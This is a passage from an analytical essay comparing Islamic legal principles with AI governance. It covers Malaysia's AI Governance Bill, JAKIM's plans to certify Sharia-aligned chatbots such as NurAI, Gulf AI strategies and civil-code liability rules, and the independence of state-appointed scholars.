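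The tiers set out what a company must do before anything goes wrong. The classical rules on who pays afterwards can favour the victim much more. Suppose a warehouse robot in Penang breaks through a fence and crushes a neighbour's van, although the company meant no harm and had tested the robot carefully. If the robot is a tool, the Majalla's rule on direct damage makes the company pay anyway. Under the Bill, the company would presumably have to report the incident, but neither Baker McKenzie nor Rahmat Lim & Partners describes a new right to compensation. The van's owner would have to use existing law, which generally means proving negligence. Access Partnership lists "accountability and redress" among the principles, so the drafters may yet add something for victims.

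The four harms also differ from the five interests that jurists protect. Both lists include life. Jurists also protect property, which the Malaysian list covers only where somebody breaks a law. They protect the mind too, and this difference may matter more. In November Gobind told parliament he was worried about children becoming emotionally dependent on AI companions, which is hard to describe as bodily injury. A jurist could place such dependence under protection of the mind, although the classical threat to the mind was wine. The drafters can add psychological harm without relying on fiqh, and given the minister's worries they probably should.

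### Identifiable persons

In June 2026 Gobind told parliament that AI has neither legal personality nor moral responsibility, so the people and organisations that develop, provide, operate or use a system must answer for it (Bernama, *AI Governance Bill To Ensure Human, Organisational Accountability*, 2026). The consultation paper turned this into the principle that responsibility must rest with identifiable persons, through a chain that others can trace.

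Most of the scholars who wrote for the Academy's Doha session had reached the same conclusion about legal personality, and a Malaysian team, Ashaari and colleagues, published a review of those papers a month before Gobind spoke. The timing is weak evidence that the review influenced him, because UNESCO's 2021 recommendation had already advised governments not to give AI systems legal personality and to keep responsibility with natural or legal persons. UNESCO's member states adopted that recommendation unanimously, and it is closer to Gobind's position than anything in Resolution 258.

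Jurists and drafters also differ on who counts as an accountable person. For the jurists it is always a human being, while Gobind included organisations, so a bank could perhaps satisfy the principle without naming the manager who approved a faulty model. Because the bank can pay for the damage but cannot repent, a jurist would still want to know who the manager was.

The two are closer on control. The office would assign each party responsibility according to how much control it has at each stage of a system's life. The Doha scholars divided liability in much the same way, and the Majalla places more responsibility on a rider than on an absent owner. Incident reports might even serve the same purpose as the neighbour's warning about a leaning wall, because a hospital that has reported a near miss can hardly claim later that it didn't know of the danger. Still, a lawyer could arrive at both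 rules without having read the Majalla.

### Influence, resemblance and Anwar's claim

No public document shows that Islamic reasoning shaped the Bill, and so far the two only resemble each other. The two law firms and Access Partnership mention no fatwa, Islamic council or religious consultee in their accounts of the consultation paper. MyDIGITAL, the government's digital agency, asked for experience in international benchmarking and comparative legal analysis in its tender for drafting the Bill, *Request for Proposal (RFP): The Development of the AI Governance Bill*, to fit "global standards and local requirements". Local requirements could include religious ones, but the phrase is weak evidence of Islamic influence. If the government publishes the consultation responses, readers will be able to see whether any religious body asked for a change and whether the drafters made it.

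Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has given some reason to expect more. In June 2024 he said that Malaysia should apply *turath*, the Islamic scholarly tradition, to AI rather than rely entirely on a Western model, according to The Star's *Don’t use AI for Islamic teachings, says MP*. In February 2026, answering an MP's question about copyright, he told parliament that the Bill would give special attention to moral and ethical questions, which he thought Western practice emphasised less than technical and legal ones. The Sun Daily's *AI Governance Bill to prioritise ethics, accountability* (2026) reported no reference to Islam in that answer. When the same MP asked whether Malaysia would classify risks as the European Union does, Anwar confirmed that the law would include a risk framework.

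The July proposals do not support Anwar's contrast with the West. The European Union's AI Act bans social scoring and manipulative systems that cause serious harm, even if nobody intended the manipulation. Malaysia's top tier would ban only what somebody intends. California passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025, before Gobind's November remarks about them. Gobind has also said that the government does not intend to regulate AI's output directly, although many moral complaints about AI concern its output, from pornography to false hadiths. Other Malaysian laws cover some of that content. Anwar's claim would be stronger if the final Bill contained a moral duty that the EU and California laws lack.

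### A federal Bill and thirteen states

The constitution gives the states power over Islamic law for Muslims, and gives parliament power over commerce, communications and most crime. Parliament can therefore require a company to test its religious chatbot and report incidents, while a state can control who teaches Islam to Muslims. In February 2024 the Federal Court struck down 16 provisions of Kelantan's Islamic criminal law, on subjects such as gambling and sexual harassment, because only parliament can legislate on them. The court might also strike down a state law that made creating deepfakes a religious offence.

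This boundary also limits state fatwas. In 2014 Selangor gazetted a fatwa that called on the federal communications regulator to block social media sites opposed to Islamic teaching. The state could publish the instruction, but the regulator gets its powers from federal law. A fatwa calling on the new AI authority to withdraw a chatbot would face the same limit.

The fourth harm could nevertheless bring religious law into the Bill by accident. Malaysia's general interpretation statute counts state enactments as "written law". A 1997 Act for the federal territories makes it an offence for a Muslim to teach Islam without official permission or to spread an opinion contrary to a gazetted fatwa. The states have similar laws. A Muslim developer in Kuala Lumpur might release a chatbot that she knows will contradict a gazetted fatwa. If that breaks the Act, she has arguably built a system intended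 to cause "harm", and the authority would have to ban it. A Hindu developer could release the same chatbot without committing either offence, because the Act applies only to Muslims.

Under the current wording, a fatwa could gain legal force over AI through a statute that never mentions religion. This is probably unintended, and the drafters could prevent it by limiting the fourth harm to federal laws that apply to everyone.

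The authority could take a more deliberate route by delegating powers to a sectoral lead, an existing body with enough legal authority, technical expertise and capacity. The central bank would qualify easily, and its Shariah Advisory Council already makes rulings that bind the courts. If the bank wrote an AI code for Islamic banks, the council could help decide which uses of AI those banks may adopt. JAKIM, the federal Islamic department, would find it harder to qualify because it cannot give orders to the state muftis.

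### JAKIM, Zetrix and NurAI

The religious authorities have been working on AI separately from the digital ministry. By early 2025 JAKIM was planning a policy framework to protect the dignity of Islam against threats from AI. An opposition MP, Ahmad Fakhruddin Fakhrurazi, questioned the plan in parliament and warned that AI could become an "unauthorised ustaz", or religious teacher. He opposed any use of AI to teach Islam.

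In a speech at a university conference on 9 September 2025, the religious affairs minister, Mohd Na'im Mokhtar, called on religious authorities to write Sharia guidelines for AI. He was worried about the use of personal data, cloned voices and faces, and content that distorts Islamic teaching (Bernama's *Religious Authorities Urged To Draft Shariah Guidelines For AI Use* (2025)). He pointed to JAKIM's guidelines on Islamic content in new media as a step in that direction. His call was not binding, and as a federal minister he had no power to make the states act.

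Four days later, JAKIM and the company Zetrix AI exchanged a letter of intent at a national gathering of religious agencies, with Anwar as a witness. Zetrix AI makes NurAI, a language model it markets as the world's first to be aligned with Sharia. According to Zetrix AI (2025), the letter covers standards for certifying and governing AI under Islamic principles, promotion of Malaysia as a centre for Islamic AI, and an official JAKIM channel on NurAI for fatwas and halal information. The Star reported in *Jakim collaborating with Zetrix AI to create world's first Shariah-compliant AI framework* (2025) that JAKIM would also guide NurAI's certification. The letter records a plan to cooperate and did not itself certify NurAI or create a standard.

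The company has much to gain. Under its former name, MY E.G. Services, it built its business on online government services, and it now also sells blockchain and AI products. Its announcement projected that the Islamic digital economy would reach US$5.74 trillion by 2030. A company that helps write a standard can steer it towards what its own model already does, and rivals would then have to meet that standard. Muslims who go to JAKIM's channel for an official answer would also end up using a commercial product.

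NurAI has since grown as a business. Zetrix AI and INCEIF University, which specialises in Islamic finance, have developed research assistants based on it. Free users may ask up to twenty questions every six hours, and subscribers get longer sessions. The partners said they were working towards a joint oversight committee and would keep in touch with JAKIM. NurAI also has a Shariah supervisory board. In *Malaysia Builds the World’s First Shariah-Aligned AI*, Zetrix AI speaks of shaping future frameworks with JAKIM, Indonesia's MUI, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy and Al-Azhar. It is unclear how far JAKIM and Zetrix AI have got with the certification standard.

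### Whether to certify AI as halal goods are certified

The best argument for certification is that ordinary users cannot check a religious chatbot for themselves. JAKIM already solves a similar problem for food, and Muslims in many countries trust its halal mark. The risk of losing a certificate would also give developers a reason to keep meeting the standard. Buyers could still choose uncertified software, so JAKIM could start without a new statute and without imposing Islamic rules on the roughly one-third of Malaysians who are not Muslim.

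An inspector could check that the chatbot quotes real fatwas and includes their conditions, that it refers questions about divorce to a human scholar, and that its owner does not sell users' confessions to advertisers. An ordinary safety regulator would probably never check the fatwas.

Certifying a chatbot differs from certifying food because an inspector can't check the answers it will give later. The head of JAKIM's halal division said in The Star's *Jakim developing AI system to simplify halal certification approval* (2024) that checking the ingredients is the hardest part of approving a halal application, and JAKIM was developing an AI system to help with it. A biscuit factory that keeps to its recipe will go on using the ingredients that were inspected, but a chatbot can give new answers after its inspection, and its developer may change the model within a week. Even a chatbot that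 gets 98 per cent of its answers right gets 2,000 wrong in every 100,000, and a certificate would make people more likely to believe the wrong ones.

Malaysia's halal regulations would not help much either, because they define halal mainly by what food and goods contain and how people prepare them. Those criteria do not suit software, so JAKIM would need a new legal definition before anyone could be prosecuted for misusing an AI certificate, as people can be for misusing the halal mark.

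Some Malaysian scholars have a deeper objection. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) as a Fatwa Assistance Tool* argues that an algorithm cannot understand the purposes of the law, public benefit or social context, all of which ijtihad requires. If that is right, no certificate could make a chatbot's own rulings sound. But the article also seeks guidelines for scholars to use AI as a supporting tool, and an inspector could certify such a tool.

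JAKIM would also have to decide which interpretation of Islam to certify. The religious affairs minister wants digital content to follow *Ahli Sunnah Wal Jamaah*, Sunni orthodoxy as Malaysian authorities define it, so a chatbot that explained Shia law fairly might not be certified. Sunni answers also depend on the state where the user lives. In 1995 the national fatwa conference declared smoking forbidden, and Selangor gazetted a fatwa to that effect, but not every state has to do the same. A certified chatbot would therefore need to ask which state a smoker lives in before saying whether he is legally bound to stop.

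Islamic finance is a better model for certifying AI than halal food certification. An Islamic bank's scholars approve a product before it goes on sale, and the bank must keep reviewing and auditing it afterwards. JAKIM could do something similar for a narrow service, such as a search tool that returns gazetted fatwas word for word, and test it again after each update. It should choose testers whom the developer does not pay, and publish the error rate beside the certificate. No one can currently test a whole language model well enough to certify it as Sharia-compliant.

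## AI rules and civil codes in the Gulf states

The six Gulf monarchies have published many AI strategies, charters and guidelines, most of which do not bind companies. A person injured there by an AI system would usually sue under the civil code, which also covers harm caused by dogs, cars and collapsing buildings. The AI documents contain little about religion, but Islamic law has a definite role in several of the civil codes.

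### Strategies and charters

*AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) compares the national AI strategies that the six GCC governments published between 2018 and 2024. Two of the researchers coded every strategy against a fixed list of themes, and their agreement was substantial (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

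They then counted how many strategies mention each of ten ethical principles. All six mention privacy, five mention accountability, five mention transparency and four mention fairness. Only the Emirati, Bahraini and Omani strategies include human oversight. The researchers also scored how unusual each principle is with the formula ln(6/*n*), where *n* is the number of strategies that mention it. Privacy scores ln(6/6), or zero, because all six strategies mention it, while a principle found in only one scores ln(6/1), or about 1.79.

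None of the ten principles is specifically religious. Albous and colleagues report only one reference to religion in a strategy, Qatar's requirement that its AI framework be consistent with the country's "social, cultural, and religious norms". They did not count citations of the Quran or fatwas, so they may have left out passing references. Qatar's requirement uses religion to limit what the framework may contain. An official could rely on it to block a chatbot that mocks Islam, but it would not help her decide how to test credit-scoring software.

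The researchers suggest that *satr al-'awrat*, the duty to keep private things covered, could inform rules on data, and that *adl*, justice, could guide the design of fair systems. These are the researchers' proposals, not the governments' reasons.

Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, SDAIA, which also helped launch the Riyadh Charter, published seven voluntary ethics principles in 2023. They include fairness, humanity, reliability and accountability, and closely resemble UNESCO's principles. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, which all six Gulf states have joined, is a simpler explanation for the shared vocabulary than a fatwa.

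*The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an official summary from the UAE Government, lists the 2024 charter's twelve principles. Most are familiar, such as safety, privacy and human oversight, though "peaceful coexistence with AI" is less common. One of the charter's aims is to balance technology with "social values", but the summary cites no Islamic source. The twelfth principle is compliance with treaties and existing laws. Those laws include the civil code, which refers to Islamic law.

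Albous and colleagues, whose comparison ends in January 2025, found no comprehensive AI statute in any Gulf state, but narrower rules already bound some companies. All six states had data protection rules, though Kuwait's covered only telecommunications and IT providers and excluded the government's own use of data. In September 2023 the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own commercial law, adopted a regulation on personal data processed by autonomous systems.

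Albous and colleagues warn of "ethicswashing", in which a government announces high principles but does not enforce them. The warning is fair for the AI strategies, but the existing laws that Albous and colleagues list deal mainly with data and cybersecurity. If the civil codes are included, companies in the Gulf already have more legal duties to the public than the AI documents suggest.

### The Saudi law of 2023

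Unlike most of its neighbours, Saudi Arabia had no civil code until 2023, and its courts decided civil disputes by traditional Islamic law (Beale & Co, *Saudi Arabia*, 2023). Two judges could reach different results by following different jurists. The king enacted a code in June 2023, and it took effect that December.

Under Article 1 of the *Civil Transactions Law* (Bureau of Experts at the Council of Ministers, 2023, official translation), judges first apply the articles of the law. If none applies, they turn to 41 general rules listed in Article 720, and only then to the provisions of sharia that are "most consistent with this Law". A judge who reaches the last step must therefore choose the juristic opinion that best fits the statute, even if his own school prefers another.

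Many of the 41 rules are legal maxims that also appear in the Majalla, such as those on harm (Rules 16 to 19) and necessity (Rules 22 and 23). These maxims fill gaps in the code, so a judge cannot use "harm shall be removed" to override an article that denies compensation.

The main article on liability, Article 120, is less traditional. It requires anyone whose fault harms another person to compensate him. The Saudi liability articles drop the classical distinction between direct and indirect causes. If a man slips and falls onto a shopkeeper's vases, he must pay under the Majalla, but under Article 120 the shopkeeper would have to show that the man was careless.

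The fault rule resembles Egypt's 1948 civil code, which drew heavily on French law. Egypt's influence is easier to see in Articles 28 and 29 of the Saudi law, on the abuse of legal rights, which closely follow Articles 4 and 5 of the Egyptian code, translated in Andersen's *Law no 131 of 1948* (2025). Both laws, for example, prohibit using a right solely to hurt someone else. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) describes the recent Saudi codes as primarily a codification of Islamic law, with guidance from international principles where Islamic law is silent or unclear. This description fits the maxims better than Article 120, because Islamic law already had a clear rule on direct harm.

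The Saudi law is stricter on harm caused by things. Under Article 132, the custodian of a thing that needs special care pays for the harm it causes unless he shows that the cause was beyond his control. Article 134 defines the custodian as whoever has actual authority over the thing, and presumes that this is the owner. Article 133 lets a person in danger demand that the custodian make the thing safe, much as a neighbour could warn the owner of a leaning wall. However, a Saudi custodian can be liable without a warning.

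It is less certain that Article 132 covers software. Article 19 recognises "non-material" things as possible objects of property rights, so a judge could treat a program as a thing. The victim would still have to persuade the judge that the program needed special care. This seems easy for software that steers a lorry and harder for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

The law also makes it possible to give AI legal personality, which most jurists would deny it. Article 17 lists the state, endowments, companies and any other entity that the law recognizes as a legal person. A royal decree could therefore make an AI system a legal person, although the system would need a representative under Article 18. The decree would not need the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's approval.

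### The Emirati code of 2025

Trowers & Hamlins' *UAE Civil Code* (2026) confirms that the UAE's new civil code took effect on 1 June 2026 and repealed the 1985 code entirely. Lawyers have had to relearn the numbering because the code shrank from 1,528 articles to 1,422, according to ATB Legal's *New UAE Civil Code* (2026).

Article 1 of the United Arab Emirates' *Federal Decree by Law No. (25) of 2025* (2025) changed how judges use fiqh. Under the UAE Ministry of Justice's *Civil Transactions Law* (1985), a judge who found no answer in the statute looked first to the Maliki and Hanbali schools, then to the Shafi'i and Hanafi schools. Judges still turn to sharia, but the new article names no school, and they choose the solution that best serves the public interest (*maslaha*). They can now draw on whichever school's reasoning is most useful for a problem, though companies will find it harder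 to predict which school a judge will choose.

Article 2 may matter more for AI, because it requires courts to interpret legislation using the rules and principles of Islamic jurisprudence. In principle this would apply to a future AI statute, even one that does not mention religion. The practical effect may be modest, because several of the interpretive rules that follow, such as the rule that a special provision limits a general one, are equally familiar to secular lawyers.

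The new code stays much closer to the jurists on harm than the Saudi law does. Article 45 repeats the hadith against inflicting or returning harm. Article 246 makes anyone whose act harms another pay for the damage, without mentioning fault. Article 247 distinguishes direct harm from harm by causation. A direct doer pays unconditionally, and if a direct doer and an indirect cause both contribute, the direct doer is responsible.

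The 1985 code had the same distinction. Its explanatory memorandum, quoted in Al Tamimi's *The standard of care for special care objects and equipment*, uses the Majalla's example of the hanging lamp. This is good evidence that the Emirati rule comes from fiqh and does not merely resemble it.

The last condition in Article 247 makes the rule less clear. A person who indirectly causes harm is liable if he did wrong or acted intentionally, "or the act led to the harm". Read literally, that condition makes the others unnecessary, because every cause leads to the harm in some sense. Courts could read it narrowly, as covering only acts that almost inevitably lead to the harm. A software company that released a faulty update would argue for the narrow reading.

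The legislators gave Islamic law a general role in Articles 1 and 2 of the new code but replaced some of its particular rules. Under the 1985 code, the keeper of an animal was liable for harm it caused only if he was at fault, a rule close to the Majalla's. According to ATB Legal, the new code presumes that he is liable unless he proves an external cause, and it treats the owner of a collapsing building similarly. Cultivating ownerless land no longer automatically makes a person its owner, as it did under a rule that ATB Legal calls classical.

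Under Article 271, whoever controls mechanical machinery, or anything that needs special care, pays for the harm it causes "except for what cannot be prevented". Egypt's code has a very similar rule, so the Saudi and Emirati laws on machines are similar.

The other Gulf codes also differ on liability for direct harm. Oman's 2013 code, like the Emirati one, holds a person who directly causes harm liable even without wrongdoing. Qatar's 2004 code and Bahrain's 2001 code base liability on fault, as Egypt's does. Kuwait's 1980 code covers both direct and indirect harm but requires a wrongful act for either. Saudi Arabia, whose judges relied most on uncodified fiqh, now has a general liability rule closer to Qatar's than to the UAE's. A state's reputation for religious strictness is therefore a poor guide to how its courts would handle an AI accident.

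### A driverless taxi in Riyadh and Dubai

Suppose a driverless taxi runs over a pedestrian who is using a crossing properly, and he loses a foot. The taxi's owner also operates it, and another company supplies the driving software. The pedestrian cannot prove that anybody was careless.

| | Riyadh | Dubai |
|---|---|---|
| Whom he sues | The custodian, presumed to be the owner | The operator |
| On what basis | Articles 132 and 134 of the Saudi law | Dubai's Law No. 9 of 2023; otherwise Article 271 of the Emirati code |
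| Must he prove fault? | No | No |
| Defence under the civil code | The cause was beyond the custodian's control | Nobody could have prevented the harm |
| How the court sets the amount | Sharia rules on bodily injury (Article 142) | Blood money where it is due, plus losses it does not cover (Article 259) |

In Riyadh, the pedestrian would first have to show that a driverless car needs special care, which should not be difficult. The owner might reply that the software company issued a faulty update, and that Article 125 excuses him from harm caused by a third party's fault. The pedestrian can answer that the owner chose the software and earned money from it. French courts generally require the excusing cause to come from outside the thing that caused the harm, but the Saudi article contains no such requirement. Article 118 also gives priority to any special rules on liability, so a transport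 regulation could change the result.

The pedestrian could also sue the software company. He would have to rely on Article 120 and prove fault, unless he could show that the company had custody of the car because it controlled how the car drove. The same difficulty arises under Emirati law, and Abdou (2025) proposes an adapted legal framework for this custodian in *Custodian of Autonomous AI Systems in the UAE*.

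According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Dubai's special law for driverless vehicles makes the operator compensate the victim and then lets the operator recover the money from "the real culprit". The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid issues law regulating operations of autonomous vehicles in Dubai* likewise describes operators as responsible for all damage from accidents. Al Tamimi's *Driverless Cars and Delivery Drones* says the victim cannot claim from the transport authority that licensed the car. But Al Tamimi's *Navigating the Road Ahead* says every driverless vehicle must carry third-party insurance, so the victim's compensation does not depend on the operator having enough money.

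Fault may still matter in Dubai if the operator blames the software company in a second dispute that does not involve the pedestrian. A court would then apply the general rules, including Article 247, and decide whether the company harmed the pedestrian directly or only contributed to the accident. The operator is much better placed than the pedestrian to argue this point because he has the car's records and a contract with the supplier.

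The two cities differ more over compensation. On the classical scale, the blood money for a foot is half the full amount. Saudi courts have used 300,000 riyals as the full amount for an accidental killing since 2011, so the pedestrian would receive 150,000. If his treatment and lost wages came to 400,000 riyals, Article 259 would let a court in Dubai compensate him for the losses that blood money does not cover. Article 142 of the Saudi law refers the judge to the sharia rules on injury, and jurists disagree about whether a victim can also claim such costs. In Saudi Arabia, he might therefore bear the remaining 250,000 riyals himself.

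The rule that helps him most, the custodian's liability, came into Arab codes from French law. Fiqh has more influence on how much he receives and, in Dubai, on who finally pays. None of these provisions came from a ruling on AI. The Saudi law predates the Academy's 2025 resolution, and the relevant Emirati rules on direct harm were already in the 1985 code.

### What the constitutions require

Under Saudi Arabia's Basic Law of 1992, the Quran and the Sunna (the Prophet's example) are the kingdom's constitution. The first article of its court procedure law, published by the Saudi Ministry of Justice (2013), requires judges to apply sharia and any of the ruler's laws that do not conflict with the Quran and Sunna. Sharia is a main or principal source of legislation under the constitutions of Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain and the UAE, and the basis of legislation under Oman's.

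These clauses do not require ministers to consult a mufti before signing an AI charter. Judges have also considered economic policy when interpreting them. In 1981 the UAE's Federal Supreme Court upheld provisions that allowed interest on bank loans, reasoning that the economy needed them. A court that accepted economic necessity as a reason to allow interest is unlikely to strike down an AI law just because a scholar objects to it.

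Clerical influence on Gulf AI rules therefore depends mostly on whether rulers ask for it. Albous and colleagues describe a government-led process that involves some companies and universities but leaves little room for civil society. The participants they name in the UAE are official AI bodies, firms such as G42, and a university.

### The proposal for an AI fatwa council

*The Islamic world should establish a Fatwa Council for AI* (2025), an opinion article in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, proposes giving religious scholars a regular role through a council that would also include technologists and ethicists. Under the proposal, the Gulf states would lead the council because they have the money, computing power and ambition. It would issue guidance, certify AI systems, train scholars in AI and help build Arabic datasets.

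The article argues that Muslims otherwise have to use systems built around other people's assumptions. It claims, without citing evidence, that facial recognition is likely to misidentify women who wear the hijab. It adds that Islamic banks can find it hard to use credit-scoring models trained on interest-based loans. The second example suits a mixed council, because an engineer could explain what the model learned from those loans and a jurist could say which parts of an Islamic contract it handles incorrectly.

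The article's other questions for the council include whether AI might lead prayer where no imam is available. Most jurists could answer this without a new institution, because the Academy already requires the imam and the congregation to share a place, and software cannot intend to pray. Another question is what a "halal algorithm" would look like for dating apps or for distributing *zakat*, the obligatory alms. That would take longer to answer, because a program can follow the rules on who may receive alms and still overlook a poor family with no bank account.

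The article does not mention that the Academy had adopted its general resolution on AI ten weeks earlier. A separate council could still be useful if it tested particular systems, which the Academy did not do. But the article does not say who would appoint the council's members, whether companies would have to obey them, or what would happen if they refused to certify a Gulf government's own system. G42, which the article praises, is chaired by the UAE's national security adviser. If the UAE government appointed the scholars, they would find it awkward to fail one of G42's models.

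### Scholars appointed by the state

Critics of official religious bodies in the Gulf argue that their scholars mostly endorse what rulers have already decided. In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, King Fahd agreed to let American troops into Saudi Arabia. About a week later, when the troops were already arriving, the Council of Senior Scholars announced that admitting them was lawful.

The case of women drivers is closer to AI because it concerned a machine and how people might use it. Senior Saudi scholars had long opposed letting women drive. As late as 2016 the Grand Mufti warned that it would expose women to evil. In September 2017 a royal decree lifted the ban and reported that most of the Council saw no religious objection. According to the decree, driving was permissible by default, and opponents had relied on the principle of blocking the means to harm, though the harms they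 feared were neither certain nor probable.

This legal reasoning was quite respectable. The Academy's 1995 test also depends on how likely a means is to lead to evil, and women were driving in every neighbouring country. The timing is harder to defend, because that evidence had been available for decades, but the Council's majority became public when the crown prince wanted women to drive to work. Scholars could use the same two arguments, permissibility and unproven harm, to approve almost any AI system that a government wanted to buy.

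Defenders of official scholars can reply that a ruling isn't wrong just because a king likes it. An appointed scholar can also raise objections in private that a preacher outside the government would have no chance to make. Sometimes rulers need the scholars' answer before they act. When gunmen seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca in November 1979, the Saudi government obtained a ruling before the main assault that its troops could fight inside the sanctuary, where violence is normally forbidden. Some historians think the scholars used the occasion to win stricter rules on public morals, which would mean they had real bargaining power.

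Official scholars also sometimes disagree with policy. The Saudi council's 1996 definition of death was stricter than the one Saudi hospitals followed. Appointed scholars therefore do not always endorse state policy, but the episode gives little reason to think they can restrain the state, because the health ministry kept its own definition. Scholars outside the official bodies have less protection. In September 2017, the month of the driving decree, Saudi authorities arrested several well-known preachers, including Salman al-Awda. Because people can go to prison for their opinions, observers cannot take other scholars' silence as agreement.

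On this record, the critics are mostly right about large political decisions but less clearly right about technical ones, where rulers may have no fixed view. A Gulf council could probably give honest advice on whether a chatbot quotes hadiths accurately. Street facial recognition would be a harder test, because the Quran forbids spying and interior ministries want the cameras. If a ministry consulted the scholars before signing a contract for such a network, and published their answer with any dissent, outsiders could compare the advice with what the ministry bought. If the scholars were consulted only afterwards and approved, outsiders would be unsure whether they had been free to refuse, however well they argued their approval.
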